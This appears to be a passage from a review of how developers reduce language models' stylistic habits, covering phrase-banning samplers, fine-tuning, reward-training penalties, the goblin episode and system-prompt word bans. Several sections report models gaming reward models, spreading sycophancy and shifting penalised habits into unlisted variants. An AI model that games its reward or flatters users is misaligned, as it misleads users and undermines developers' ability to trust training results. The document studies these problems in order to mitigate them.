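In a test with the default settings, training lowered the rejected token's logit by 3.93 on average and raised the preferred tokens' logits by 1.23. In the princess example, those changes would lower Elara's probability from 0.70 to about 0.01 and bring Nadia to 0.39, Freya to 0.33 and Isolde to 0.26. Fine-tuning thus changes the weights to produce almost exactly the same redistribution as the filter, and the replacements are still the names the model already ranked next.

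Paech and colleagues left most of the network unchanged, training only the last five layers and the final step that turns the model's internal state into token scores. Given the same text, the earlier layers compute exactly what they did before. For Llama-3.3-70B, which was more easily damaged, they trained only that final step and removed 66% of the listed phrases.

### How the methods compare

Paech and colleagues ran their main comparison on Gemma-3-12b with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 phrases. GPT-5 scored the stories out of 100 on criteria such as grammar, coherence and repetition. The unmodified model scored 67.8.

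| Length of list | Phrases removed, FTPO | Writing score, FTPO | Phrases removed, DPO | Writing score, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 82% | 63.0 |
| 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 81% | 58.2 |
| 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 81% | 54.6 |

The sampler, set to a complete ban, removed every listed phrase and scored slightly higher for writing quality than the unmodified model. FTPO removed 83% to 92% of the phrases, and Paech and colleagues describe its writing quality as within 1% of the original. They report that DPO lowered the score by 6 to 15 points, though the scores in the table imply roughly 5 to 13. With the longest list, plain token banning's score fell to 28, and the stories filled up with misspellings and incoherent sentences.

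FTPO does better than DPO, but its advantage depends on the settings. DPO has a parameter, β, that limits how far the model can move from its starting point, and the main comparison set it to 0.1. In a test with β at 1.0 and a list of 1,000 phrases, DPO lost less than 1% in quality but removed only 75% of the phrases, compared with 94% for FTPO.

FTPO also lowered the model's scores in some cases. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged much longer stories. The unmodified model scored 51.3, the FTPO versions scored between 47.5 and 52.3, and the DPO versions scored as low as 26.9. FTPO with the shortest list lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 55.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

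FTPO counts as changing a model's tendency to use the listed phrases, not only hiding it. With no ban in place, the phrases stayed rare on 1,000 prompts that Paech and colleagues had kept out of training, and the pattern was similar on 96 prompts from another collection. The fine-tuned models could still largely produce a listed phrase when a prompt required it three times, but that shows only that they kept the ability to use it.

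### What a list of phrases leaves out

It is much harder to tell whether anything broader changed. Paech and colleagues acknowledge that "slop" can also refer to themes and styles, and that they counted words and short phrases because these are easier to extract. If the model had a habit of writing stories in which the heroine enters a mysterious forest and discovers her own strength, the scores would be the same whether or not that habit survived. They also wouldn't reflect changes in the use of clichés that weren't on the list.

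The sampler can also use search patterns to remove some constructions whose wording varies. In stories by Qwen3-4b, it removed every match for the "not X, but Y" construction. The contrast could still appear in a form the patterns don't match, such as "X was only the surface. Underneath lay Y."

FTPO kept Gemma's variety of vocabulary between 95% and 101% of its original level, while DPO reduced it to between 74% and 91%. This makes it unlikely that FTPO narrowed the model's vocabulary to a handful of substitutes for the removed phrases. But a general measure of vocabulary would barely change if the model replaced the name Elara with Nadia in every story.

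Paech and colleagues also profiled the words and phrases that Gemma overused after fine-tuning, and compared this profile with those of other models and human authors. It was closer to the human authors' profiles than that of any other model they tested. This is better evidence of a wider change, because the profile would include newly overused phrases as well as old ones. However, many models overuse the same phrases, so deleting those phrases moves a model's profile away from the others almost automatically.

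The quality scores are also somewhat uncertain because AI models assigned them. A model that favors the same phrases about whispering voices may not lower its scores for repetition that a human reader would find tiresome. Paech and colleagues leave human ratings and tests with AI detectors to future work.

### Fine-tuning on one author's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used human ratings and detectors, with no list of banned phrases. They gave the model a human writer's prose to imitate. This differs greatly from Antislop, which replaces a banned phrase with the model's own second choice.

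The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, ranging from two books by Tony Tulathimutte to 22 by Haruki Murakami, and split them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They used GPT-4o to describe what happened in each passage. For each author, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the original passages, which trained it to write scenes in that author's style from plain summaries.

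For comparison, they prompted ordinary versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate 50 authors, including these 30. Each prompt contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of the scene. Writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing received the same prompts. Readers then compared human and AI excerpts of up to 450 words without knowing which was which. The readers were 28 of these MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people without that training.

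The results below are odds ratios. A value above 1 means readers favoured the AI excerpt, and a value below 1 means they favoured the human one.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| MFA readers, quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
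| General readers, quality of writing | 1.82 | 5.42 |

These ratios make the readers' preferences look more lopsided than they were. After fine-tuning, the MFA readers picked the AI excerpt about 74% of the time for style (a ratio of 8.16) and about 58% of the time for quality (1.87). Before fine-tuning, a ratio of 0.13 meant that they picked it about a quarter of the time. The size of the improvement was almost unrelated to how much an author had written.

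The readers' comments on one scene, based on Tulathimutte's fiction, suggest what fine-tuning changed. In the scene, a man comes out to everyone he knows by email. The prompted GPT-4o compared his draft subject lines to tarot cards and the weeks that followed to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three MFA readers chose the human version and complained that GPT-4o's language was overwrought. When the fine-tuned model wrote the scene, all three chose the AI version, and two praised its narrative voice.

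The detectors' results changed even more. Pangram classified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI writing, but only 3% (one in 30) of the fine-tuned ones. With GPTZero, another detector, the share fell from 91% to zero. Copying doesn't explain the drop, because phrases found in the author's own books made up at most about 10% of the words in a fine-tuned excerpt, and for five authors the excerpts contained no such phrases.

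### Whether the quirks were reduced or masked

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried to find out why the expert readers had changed their minds. Among the prompted excerpts, MFA readers tended to reject those that Pangram scored as more likely to be AI. The odds of their choosing an excerpt for style were about one-sixth as high if it had the highest possible score as if it had the lowest. General readers didn't penalise these excerpts in the same way.

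The researchers then estimated how much of this penalty particular stylistic features could explain. One was cliché density, the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed candidate clichés, two of the researchers checked them separately, and only those that both accepted counted. Clichés explained 16.4% of the penalty for the prompted excerpts and 1.3% for the fine-tuned ones, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With two other features included, the shares were 25.4% and −3.2%. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "reduces rather than merely masks artificial stylistic signatures".

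That conclusion doesn't follow from these percentages. After fine-tuning, Pangram gave nearly every excerpt a low score, and the MFA readers no longer preferred the excerpts with lower scores, so there was hardly any penalty left for clichés to explain. The share would have dropped to almost nothing if the clichés had disappeared, but it could also have dropped if they had stayed and the detector had stopped flagging the text. Comparing the cliché density of the two sets of excerpts would be a more direct test.

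Even before fine-tuning, the three features together left about three-quarters of the penalty unexplained, so most of what made a text both detectable and unappealing to experts was something the researchers hadn't measured.

The readers' choices are stronger evidence that the writing itself had changed. Nobody had told the model which features to avoid or given the readers a list of things to look for. Swapping a few words seems unlikely to have satisfied trained writers who were comparing the text with work by their peers.

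After fine-tuning, the researchers had ordinary GPT-4o correct errors and awkward constructions in the excerpts, so readers were judging the combined output of a fine-tuned model and an unmodified one. This makes the quality ratings harder to interpret. It probably doesn't explain the fall in detection, because edits by an unmodified model would be more likely to add AI style than to remove it. The sample of fine-tuned writing was also small, with one excerpt for each of the 30 authors.

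The prompts also supplied the characters, the events and their order. The experiment therefore did not test whether fine-tuning changed the kinds of stories the model would invent, and neither did Antislop.

The excerpts also don't show what happened to the model's tendencies outside this task. The request for each fine-tuned excerpt was much like the ones in training, which asked for a passage about certain events in a certain author's style. The training took one to three passes through the author's books. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning suppressed a model's unused expressions long before it erased them internally, so the old style could easily have survived alongside the new one.

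A simple test would be to ask the Murakami model for kinds of writing that Murakami never published, such as a cover letter or a meeting summary. If the usual AI phrases came back, fine-tuning would have taught the model a second style for fiction and left its default style in place. If they did not appear, that would be much stronger evidence that the tendency had changed.

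## Reward training experiments: penalising habits while the reward still favours them

In fine-tuning, a model learns by imitating text, while in reward training it learns from the scores its own answers receive. A style penalty lowers the score of any answer that shows a listed habit, but it doesn't change the reward model. If the reward model gives extra points for the habit, the model being trained can still score higher by keeping the habit in a form the penalty misses.

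### How a reward model comes to favour surface features

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. Its scores r are supposed to predict those choices:

p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

As before, σ converts any number into a probability. The pairs record which answer won but not why. If winning answers contain lists more often than losing ones, a bonus for lists improves the predictions, even if the raters only cared about the content.

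In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used training dataset. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then used a language model to write new pairs that differed mainly in one feature. When that feature was list formatting, the models they tested chose the list 89.5% of the time.

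Those two percentages come from different pairs. People usually chose the list in the new pairs too, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of them. Reward models failed more clearly on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. They favoured flattery about as often as people did, but chatbots acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

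Newer reward models still have such biases, though not always in the expected direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. An older one favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones too often. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right, it favoured agreeing with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Scores also rose or fell slightly with how typical an answer was of particular models' writing, so a reward model may favour a recognisable AI style directly.

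*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) discusses other known biases, including paragraph breaks, bold text and the exclamation mark in "Sure!". A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. A reward signal also led OpenAI's models to mention goblins.

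### How large a penalty has to be

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in the scores becomes a habit in the model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the procedure of raters and reward models described earlier. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.) In an idealised version of reward training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

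p_old × e^(k × r)

where k sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose a habit adds a fixed bonus g to the score of any answer that contains it, and a penalty takes away λ. Training then multiplies the odds of the habit by e^(k × (g − λ)).

With k at 5 and a bonus of 0.8, a habit that starts in 5% of answers ends up in about 74%. A penalty of 0.5 holds it to about 19%, still nearly four times the starting rate. A penalty of 0.8 cancels the bonus and leaves the habit at 5%. A penalty larger than the bonus pushes it below 5%, but the odds never reach zero.

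Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty of this kind for sycophancy, calculated to be just large enough to stop training from increasing it. They haven't tested the penalty in training, but they did test the explanation of how the bias spreads. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistaken belief, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to those that corrected the mistake. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

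### Penalties that change during training

In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested a method called Dynalize, which adds penalties as new habits appear. The reward for each reply is

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The list of penalties starts empty. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies along with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the replies that scored above average for their prompt, since the reward model already discourages whatever the low-scoring ones do. It describes a habit in a sentence or two, and the description becomes a penalty if the habit appears in replies to at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it. Each round adds at most one penalty. A smaller model checks every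 new reply against the whole list, and the software drops a penalty once none of the sampled replies trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and fiction. In the counselling task, the model wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, scored by a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the fiction task, it wrote short stories from prompts, scored by a reward model trained on readers' preferences. For comparison, they also trained the model on each task without penalties.

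At each step, the model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. A made-up group of three shows how penalties change the result:

| Reply | Score | Penalties | Reward | Compared with group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two penalised habits | 1.6 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −0.43 |
| Plain | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.03 |
| Variant not on the list | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | +0.47 |

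Without penalties, the first reply would score highest. The penalties lower its reward to 0.6, below the plain reply's, but the unlisted variant scores higher than both. Training therefore makes the variant more likely and the plain reply very slightly less likely. If GLM 5.2 detects the variant and adds a penalty for it, the variant's reward drops to 1.0, the same as the plain reply's. Both are now above the group average, so training favours the plain reply for the first time.

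A model can also offset a fixed penalty by adding more of whatever earns points, a weakness that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out in a related kind of training. If the first reply had scored 2.6, it would have won despite both habits. The paper's remedy is a clause that cancels all the credit for one part of the assessment when a serious fault appears, so that extra material in that part can't compensate for it.

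### What the model learned without penalties

Training without penalties made the model repetitive. In counselling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In fiction, nearly every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, regardless of the prompt.

More than 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the habits GLM 5.2 had described in the penalised run, and the average reply showed more than four. One patient said all he could do about stress was pray. The model said "Okay", listed his other worries back to him, and asked whether he wanted to talk about something else or keep going. The penalised model said it was glad he had prayer to turn to and asked what he was praying about.

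The habits weren't confined to the text that the reward model scored. By the end of the fiction training, 59% of the model's chains of thought named WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that the prompts came from, up from 1% at the start. The reward model never saw this reasoning. But training that rewards a story also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. Baldo and colleagues worry that repetitive reasoning would be less useful to people who monitor models. (Penalising the reasoning text directly has its own risks for monitoring.)

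Naming a forum is a different habit from writing about galaxies, so this is better evidence that a new routine formed in the reasoning than that one spread there from the stories. Either way, a filter that cleaned up the finished stories would have left the routine in place.

### Whether the penalties improved the writing

Baldo and colleagues measured quality with two outside benchmarks that played no part in training. MindEval simulates conversations with 50 patients and rates the counselling from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100. The late scores below are averages over steps 150 to 200:

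| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Fiction, best | Fiction, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. With penalties, the benchmark scores rose higher and fell less. The penalties lowered the reward only slightly in counselling, where the reward model's average score late in training was 0.92 instead of 1.00.

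The MindEval results are evidence against the view that penalties change only surface style. One of MindEval's five criteria covers natural wording and freedom from templates. The score on that criterion rose by 1.14 points, which accounts for about half of the overall gain. Scores on the other four, which include clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points each.

Developers could have got about two-thirds of the late improvement from penalties with a simpler remedy, stopping training early, though they would have needed an outside benchmark to know when to stop. At its best point, the model trained without penalties was only 0.15 points behind the penalised model's late average, and the gaps on the four criteria other than wording were between 0.03 and 0.19.

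The quality scores also came from AI judges. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations. Two other models rated the same conversations and found late gains of 0.46 and 0.64 points, so the result isn't specific to GLM 5.2's scoring. But AI judges may share a bias against formulaic replies, which could lower their scores for empathy or competence too. Ratings from psychologists would settle this better than ratings from more AI judges.

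Some of the penalties were for style, such as using em dashes "between nearly every clause", but others were for substance. In counselling, the model was penalised for telling patients what they had realised before they had said so. In fiction, it was penalised for villains who abandon their beliefs after a short speech and for twists in which a harmful act turns out to have saved lives. Removing these faults would improve the writing even if every stylistic habit stayed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that penalising em dashes or stock openings alone would raise quality.

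### Whether the habits went away

The penalised model wrote its test replies without any list in force. Its replies showed an average of fewer than two of the described habits, compared with more than four for the model trained without penalties. By the definition used here, the penalised model's tendencies were different.

But the penalties may have prevented more habits than they removed. Without penalties, the number of habits per reply almost tripled during training and ended above four, so the model probably started with around one and a half. The penalised model averaged fewer than two, which would be close to where it began.

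Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, and the software removed their penalties. Some of the most common habits persisted at low rates until the end. The idealised formula above predicts something like this, because a penalty lowers a habit's odds but never to zero. The smaller model that checked the replies may also have missed some cases, and some of what remained may have been harmless, as when a counsellor has a good reason to offer a patient two options.

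The reward model did not learn anything from the penalties either. If developers deleted the list but kept training the language model, the old incentives would return, and the habits probably would too. In the fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, no remaining incentive pushed the model back towards "Elara".

### Correcting the reward model

An alternative is to stop the reward model from favouring the habits. Baldo and colleagues tried this in counselling. They built about 15,000 pairs of replies to the same prompt, each with a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties and another that triggered at least one. They labelled the penalty-free replies as better, added the pairs to the original 30,000 or so training examples, and trained a new reward model.

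The model being trained exploited the new reward model too. Quality rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and when the researchers ran Dynalize again, it found mostly different habits. Some were almost the opposite of the old ones. The first list had many penalties for padding, while the second included one for ending a conversation with a bare "Night." A few habits survived the correction, including asking several questions at once and repeating the patient's words back before asking a question.

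The corrective pairs taught the new reward model about the habits they contained, and the model trained with it found other ways to score well, which is displacement at the level of the reward. Accuracy on a test set of human preferences did not reveal this, since it was 78.5% for the old reward model and 78.6% for the new one.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain why such tests can miss the problem. They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved to another feature, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Training pushes the model to write answers unlike those in the set, and the new bias may appear only in those new answers. Researchers have to train a model on the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select answers, and then check the resulting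 answers for other biases. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed.

Lamparth and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. At the highest setting, its answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, which would have looked like a success if length were the only measure. But the confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, to which reward models already tend to give lower scores.

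Other experiments suggest that corrections work better when they are part of the training itself. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reward training doubled the length of one Qwen model's answers, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A reward rescaled to account for length kept them at 1,178, while the model's score on a test of chat quality rose from 77.2 to 92.8. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480 when the reward stayed fixed, but only from 553 to 648 when the researchers kept refitting it to the model's latest answers. They didn't have to remove length from the reward to limit this growth.

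Baldo and colleagues corrected their reward model only once. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of collecting new preferences, retraining the reward model and training a small language model on it. The reward models became harder to exploit, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. A large model supplied the preferences instead of human raters, so they were cheaper and more consistent than human preferences would be.

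### Why a moving list differs from a list of words

A program can check for a fixed list of words easily and exactly, without any judgement, but a description of a habit covers more. The penalty that caught "Okay" was for opening with conversational filler, and its description also listed "Nice." and "Sounds good" as examples. Replacing "Okay" with either of these would satisfy a ban on the word but would still be penalised. A description can also allow for normal use. At the end of training, the penalised model still used an occasional em dash, which a word filter would have deleted but the penalty allowed because it applied only to overuse.

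The checking model's judgement can fail, though. In one sample conversation, the model trained without penalties opened with "Okay", while the penalised model opened with "Got it." That looks like the same filler in different words, and either the checking model missed it or the penalty was too small to remove it. One example can't show how often this happened.

The other difference is that the list tracks the model's habits. Nobody writing a list for fiction in advance would have included "galactic". Fixed criteria also tend to reward what an answer includes and rarely address what it should avoid. In the collections examined in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 90.2% of the weight was on including something and 8.6% on leaving something out. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) describe a habit this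 encourages, in which a model praises its own answer as the most relevant advice and the AI grader accepts the claim. They wrote new criteria during training by comparing the model's latest answers with those of an earlier version, which improved results by up to 8% over fixed criteria.

*RARE* (2026) made a more direct comparison by continuing a partly trained model's training with either the original criteria or a revised set. The revised set's advantage grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after twenty. In *DR Tulu* (2025), criteria added during training reduced irrelevant code in a research assistant's answers. Baldo and colleagues compared their moving list only with no list, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from updating it.

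A penalty list updated during training also always lags behind the model's habits. Replies opening with "Okay" spread just as fast in the penalised run as in the other one until a penalty for them was added at around step 47. The model's habits can also keep changing after a penalty is added. Of the 20 counselling penalties, five were for explaining the science or reasoning behind an exercise when the patient hadn't asked, and they joined the list at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. The check for duplicates may have failed, in which case a reply could lose up to 2.5 points for a single explanation. Or the model may have kept producing new kinds of explanation, each different enough from the last to need its own penalty.

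## Observations of deployed systems: goblins, "delve" and the em dash

When a company finds an annoying habit in a deployed model, it usually tries several remedies at once and publishes little about how well each one worked. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which is more detailed than most such accounts, traces how ChatGPT came to fill its metaphors with goblins and describes what the company did about it.

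### How the goblins spread

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. The company found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common. Nobody was especially worried, because a single "little goblin" in an answer seemed harmless.

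With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much bigger rise in mentions of goblins. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in answers to people who had selected "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT then offered. Its system prompt instructed the model to be a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Those shares imply that the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

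OpenAI looked at reward training because a prompt that asks for playfulness will produce some odd metaphors but doesn't explain why goblins became more common from one model to the next. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher, and it did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

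The company applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in use, but as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt. These ordinary answers presumably started at a much lower rate, but they make up nearly all of ChatGPT's traffic and contained a third of all goblin mentions.

OpenAI also describes a loop that could have spread the habit further. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain goblins, so the model writes about goblins more often. Some of its answers then become examples for later fine-tuning, which makes goblins more likely still. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 did contain many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.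 The habit had therefore reached the data, but it is less clear how much of the spread the loop explains, because OpenAI didn't report training a model with and without those examples.

### Four remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This removed the prompt that triggered most of the mentions, but the model still tended to bring up goblins without it. If Nerdy's users then saw goblins only as often as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

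Removing the reward comes closest to addressing the cause. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, the penalties worked against a reward model that still gave the habits higher scores, whereas here the incentive was gone. But removing the reward only affects later training, so it can't undo what a model has already learned or take the goblins out of any examples that earlier models have written.

Filtering the training data removes examples that contain creature words, so the model no longer trains on its own answers that use them. In that sense, filtering acts on a cause of the habit. But because the filter selected examples by those words, it would have kept an equally strained metaphor that didn't mention a creature. The model might also keep the habit after filtering, since models can pick up traits from examples that never mention them.

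GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed them immediately, and the company added a ban to the system prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the prompt stated the ban twice. The ban covered "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. Another style rule, against platitudes of the form "I will do X, not Y", appeared just before the second statement of the ban.

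The ban applies only to wording, though it is better written than a plain list. The phrase about other creatures rules out easy substitutes such as gnomes, and a user can still ask about pigeons. But the ban doesn't cover other kinds of forced whimsy. Gizmodo's reporter looked at chat logs from a Google employee whose GPT-5.5 agent kept writing "goblin", and thought the model was using it in place of a word like "thingy". If so, a model under the ban would still have to use some word for that purpose, and counting goblins wouldn't show which one.

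OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex with every line about goblins deleted from its instructions, for people who want to "let the creatures run free". This is the switch-off test described earlier. OpenAI offered it as a joke, which makes sense only if the habit comes back once those lines are gone.

OpenAI gave no figures for the effect of removing the reward, filtering the data or adding the ban. GPT-5.5, then its newest model, had begun training too early to benefit fully from the first two, so a later model would be a better test. But OpenAI would have applied both remedies to that model, so a drop in mentions of goblins wouldn't show which was responsible. OpenAI also didn't report whether other whimsical metaphors became rarer along with the creatures. That information would help show whether the model had become less prone to forced playfulness in general or only used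 certain words less.

### Word bans in Claude's system prompts

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, so outsiders can see when style bans are added or removed. The 2024 prompt included an instruction to avoid opening with "Certainly!" and similar filler. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) thought this hinted at annoying behaviour that Anthropic had tried to correct. A year later, in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, he suggested that a system prompt can often be read as a list of what the model used to do.

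In *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, Breunig (2025) calls such lines "hot fixes", short instructions that cover a problem until the company has a more robust solution. Claude 4's prompt dropped all the hot fixes Breunig had identified in Claude 3.7's. Yet Claude 4 still answered correctly when he asked how many Rs there are in "strawberry", a question models used to get wrong. Breunig thinks reinforcement learning had almost certainly replaced the old instruction. A rule that only hides a problem can thus be a stopgap until training changes the model, although counting letters is an ability, and a tendency to favor certain words may be harder to train away.

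In February 2026, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 banned "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The prompt for Opus 4.7 dropped the ban in April, and Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, presumed that the new model no longer had the problem. On 1 September, the ban returned in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) places in a tier above Opus. The prompt for Fable 5 hadn't included it, and Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, again describes the new ban as a hot fix.

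This time the ban came with the explanation that Claude is honest by default and that these words "come off as disingenuous". That explanation also applies to words that aren't on the list. Replacing "honestly" with "frankly" would comply with the list but would still be an attempt to persuade the reader of the model's sincerity.

The prompts alone can't establish that Anthropic trained the habit out of one model and then found it in another. Anthropic may have dropped the ban in April for some other reason. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, also found that parts of the full prompt remain unpublished, so a ban missing from the published text may exist elsewhere. Counting the banned words in the models' output would be more convincing. This would be easy, because Anthropic doesn't use these prompts when programmers reach Claude through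 its API, the interface for other software, so anyone can run the model without the ban.

### "Delve" in scientific papers

Published writing offers far more text, but nobody knows which parts of it a model wrote. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem with a method from studies of pandemic deaths, in which epidemiologists compare the number of deaths expected in a normal year with the actual number. Kobak and colleagues compared expected and actual word frequencies in 14.4 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to mid-2024.

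For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to get q, the share of 2024 abstracts that would be expected to contain it. They compared this with p, the share that did:

δ = p − q and r = p / q

The ratio r picks out rare words that surged, such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The gap δ picks out common words that surged, such as "potential", which had a gap of 0.045. This means the share of abstracts containing it was 4.5 percentage points higher than the trend predicted. If AI caused the whole increase, it was used in writing at least 4.5% of abstracts.

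Counting abstracts that contained any of 222 rarer words raised this minimum to 11.1%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "additionally", gave 11.0%. In earlier years, most excess words were related to a subject, such as "ebola" or "lockdown". In 2024, 319 of the 382 excess words were style words, mostly verbs, so a change of topic is a poor explanation for the surge.

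The estimates varied widely by country, from 4% or less in Britain and Australia to more than 15% in China, South Korea and Taiwan. Kobak and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect editing. Native speakers might use AI just as often but be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words, and the method can't detect authors who do that.

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked monthly word counts in about 1.3 million abstracts on the preprint site arXiv. "Delve" and "intricate" began to appear less often around April 2024, just after two widely cited papers had named "intricate" and other words as signs of AI writing. "Significant", which Geng and Trotta had flagged in a less noticed paper, kept getting more common. "Is" and "are", which ChatGPT tends to avoid, kept getting rarer.

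The pattern continued into 2025. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms. Thirty of them became less common in 2025, compared with only four the year before. The table gives the share of articles containing each of five words:

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
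|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| pivotal | 4.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| underscore | 0.7% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| enhance | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

The largest update is *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2.5 million full papers up to 2025. Of 14,484 words, 796 surged after 2022 and stayed high, about eleven times as many as the 71, including "delve", that rose and then dropped. Another 199 declined, including plain words like "good", "show" and "happen". Anyone who judged AI's influence on science by "delve" alone would have concluded that this influence more than halved in 2025. A broader count shows an increase in at least one field. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied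 Kobak and colleagues' method to abstracts in civil and environmental engineering, and estimated that AI had influenced 15.3% of them in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025.

### Changed models or careful authors

Geng and Trotta think the decline began because authors changed their behavior. Other researchers had credited GPT-4o, but OpenAI released it in May 2024 and the decline had started in April. A new model would also need time to affect published abstracts. Their argument is reasonable for the start of the decline but weaker for its continuation, because by 2025 most authors were probably using newer models. Companies also update chatbots between named releases.

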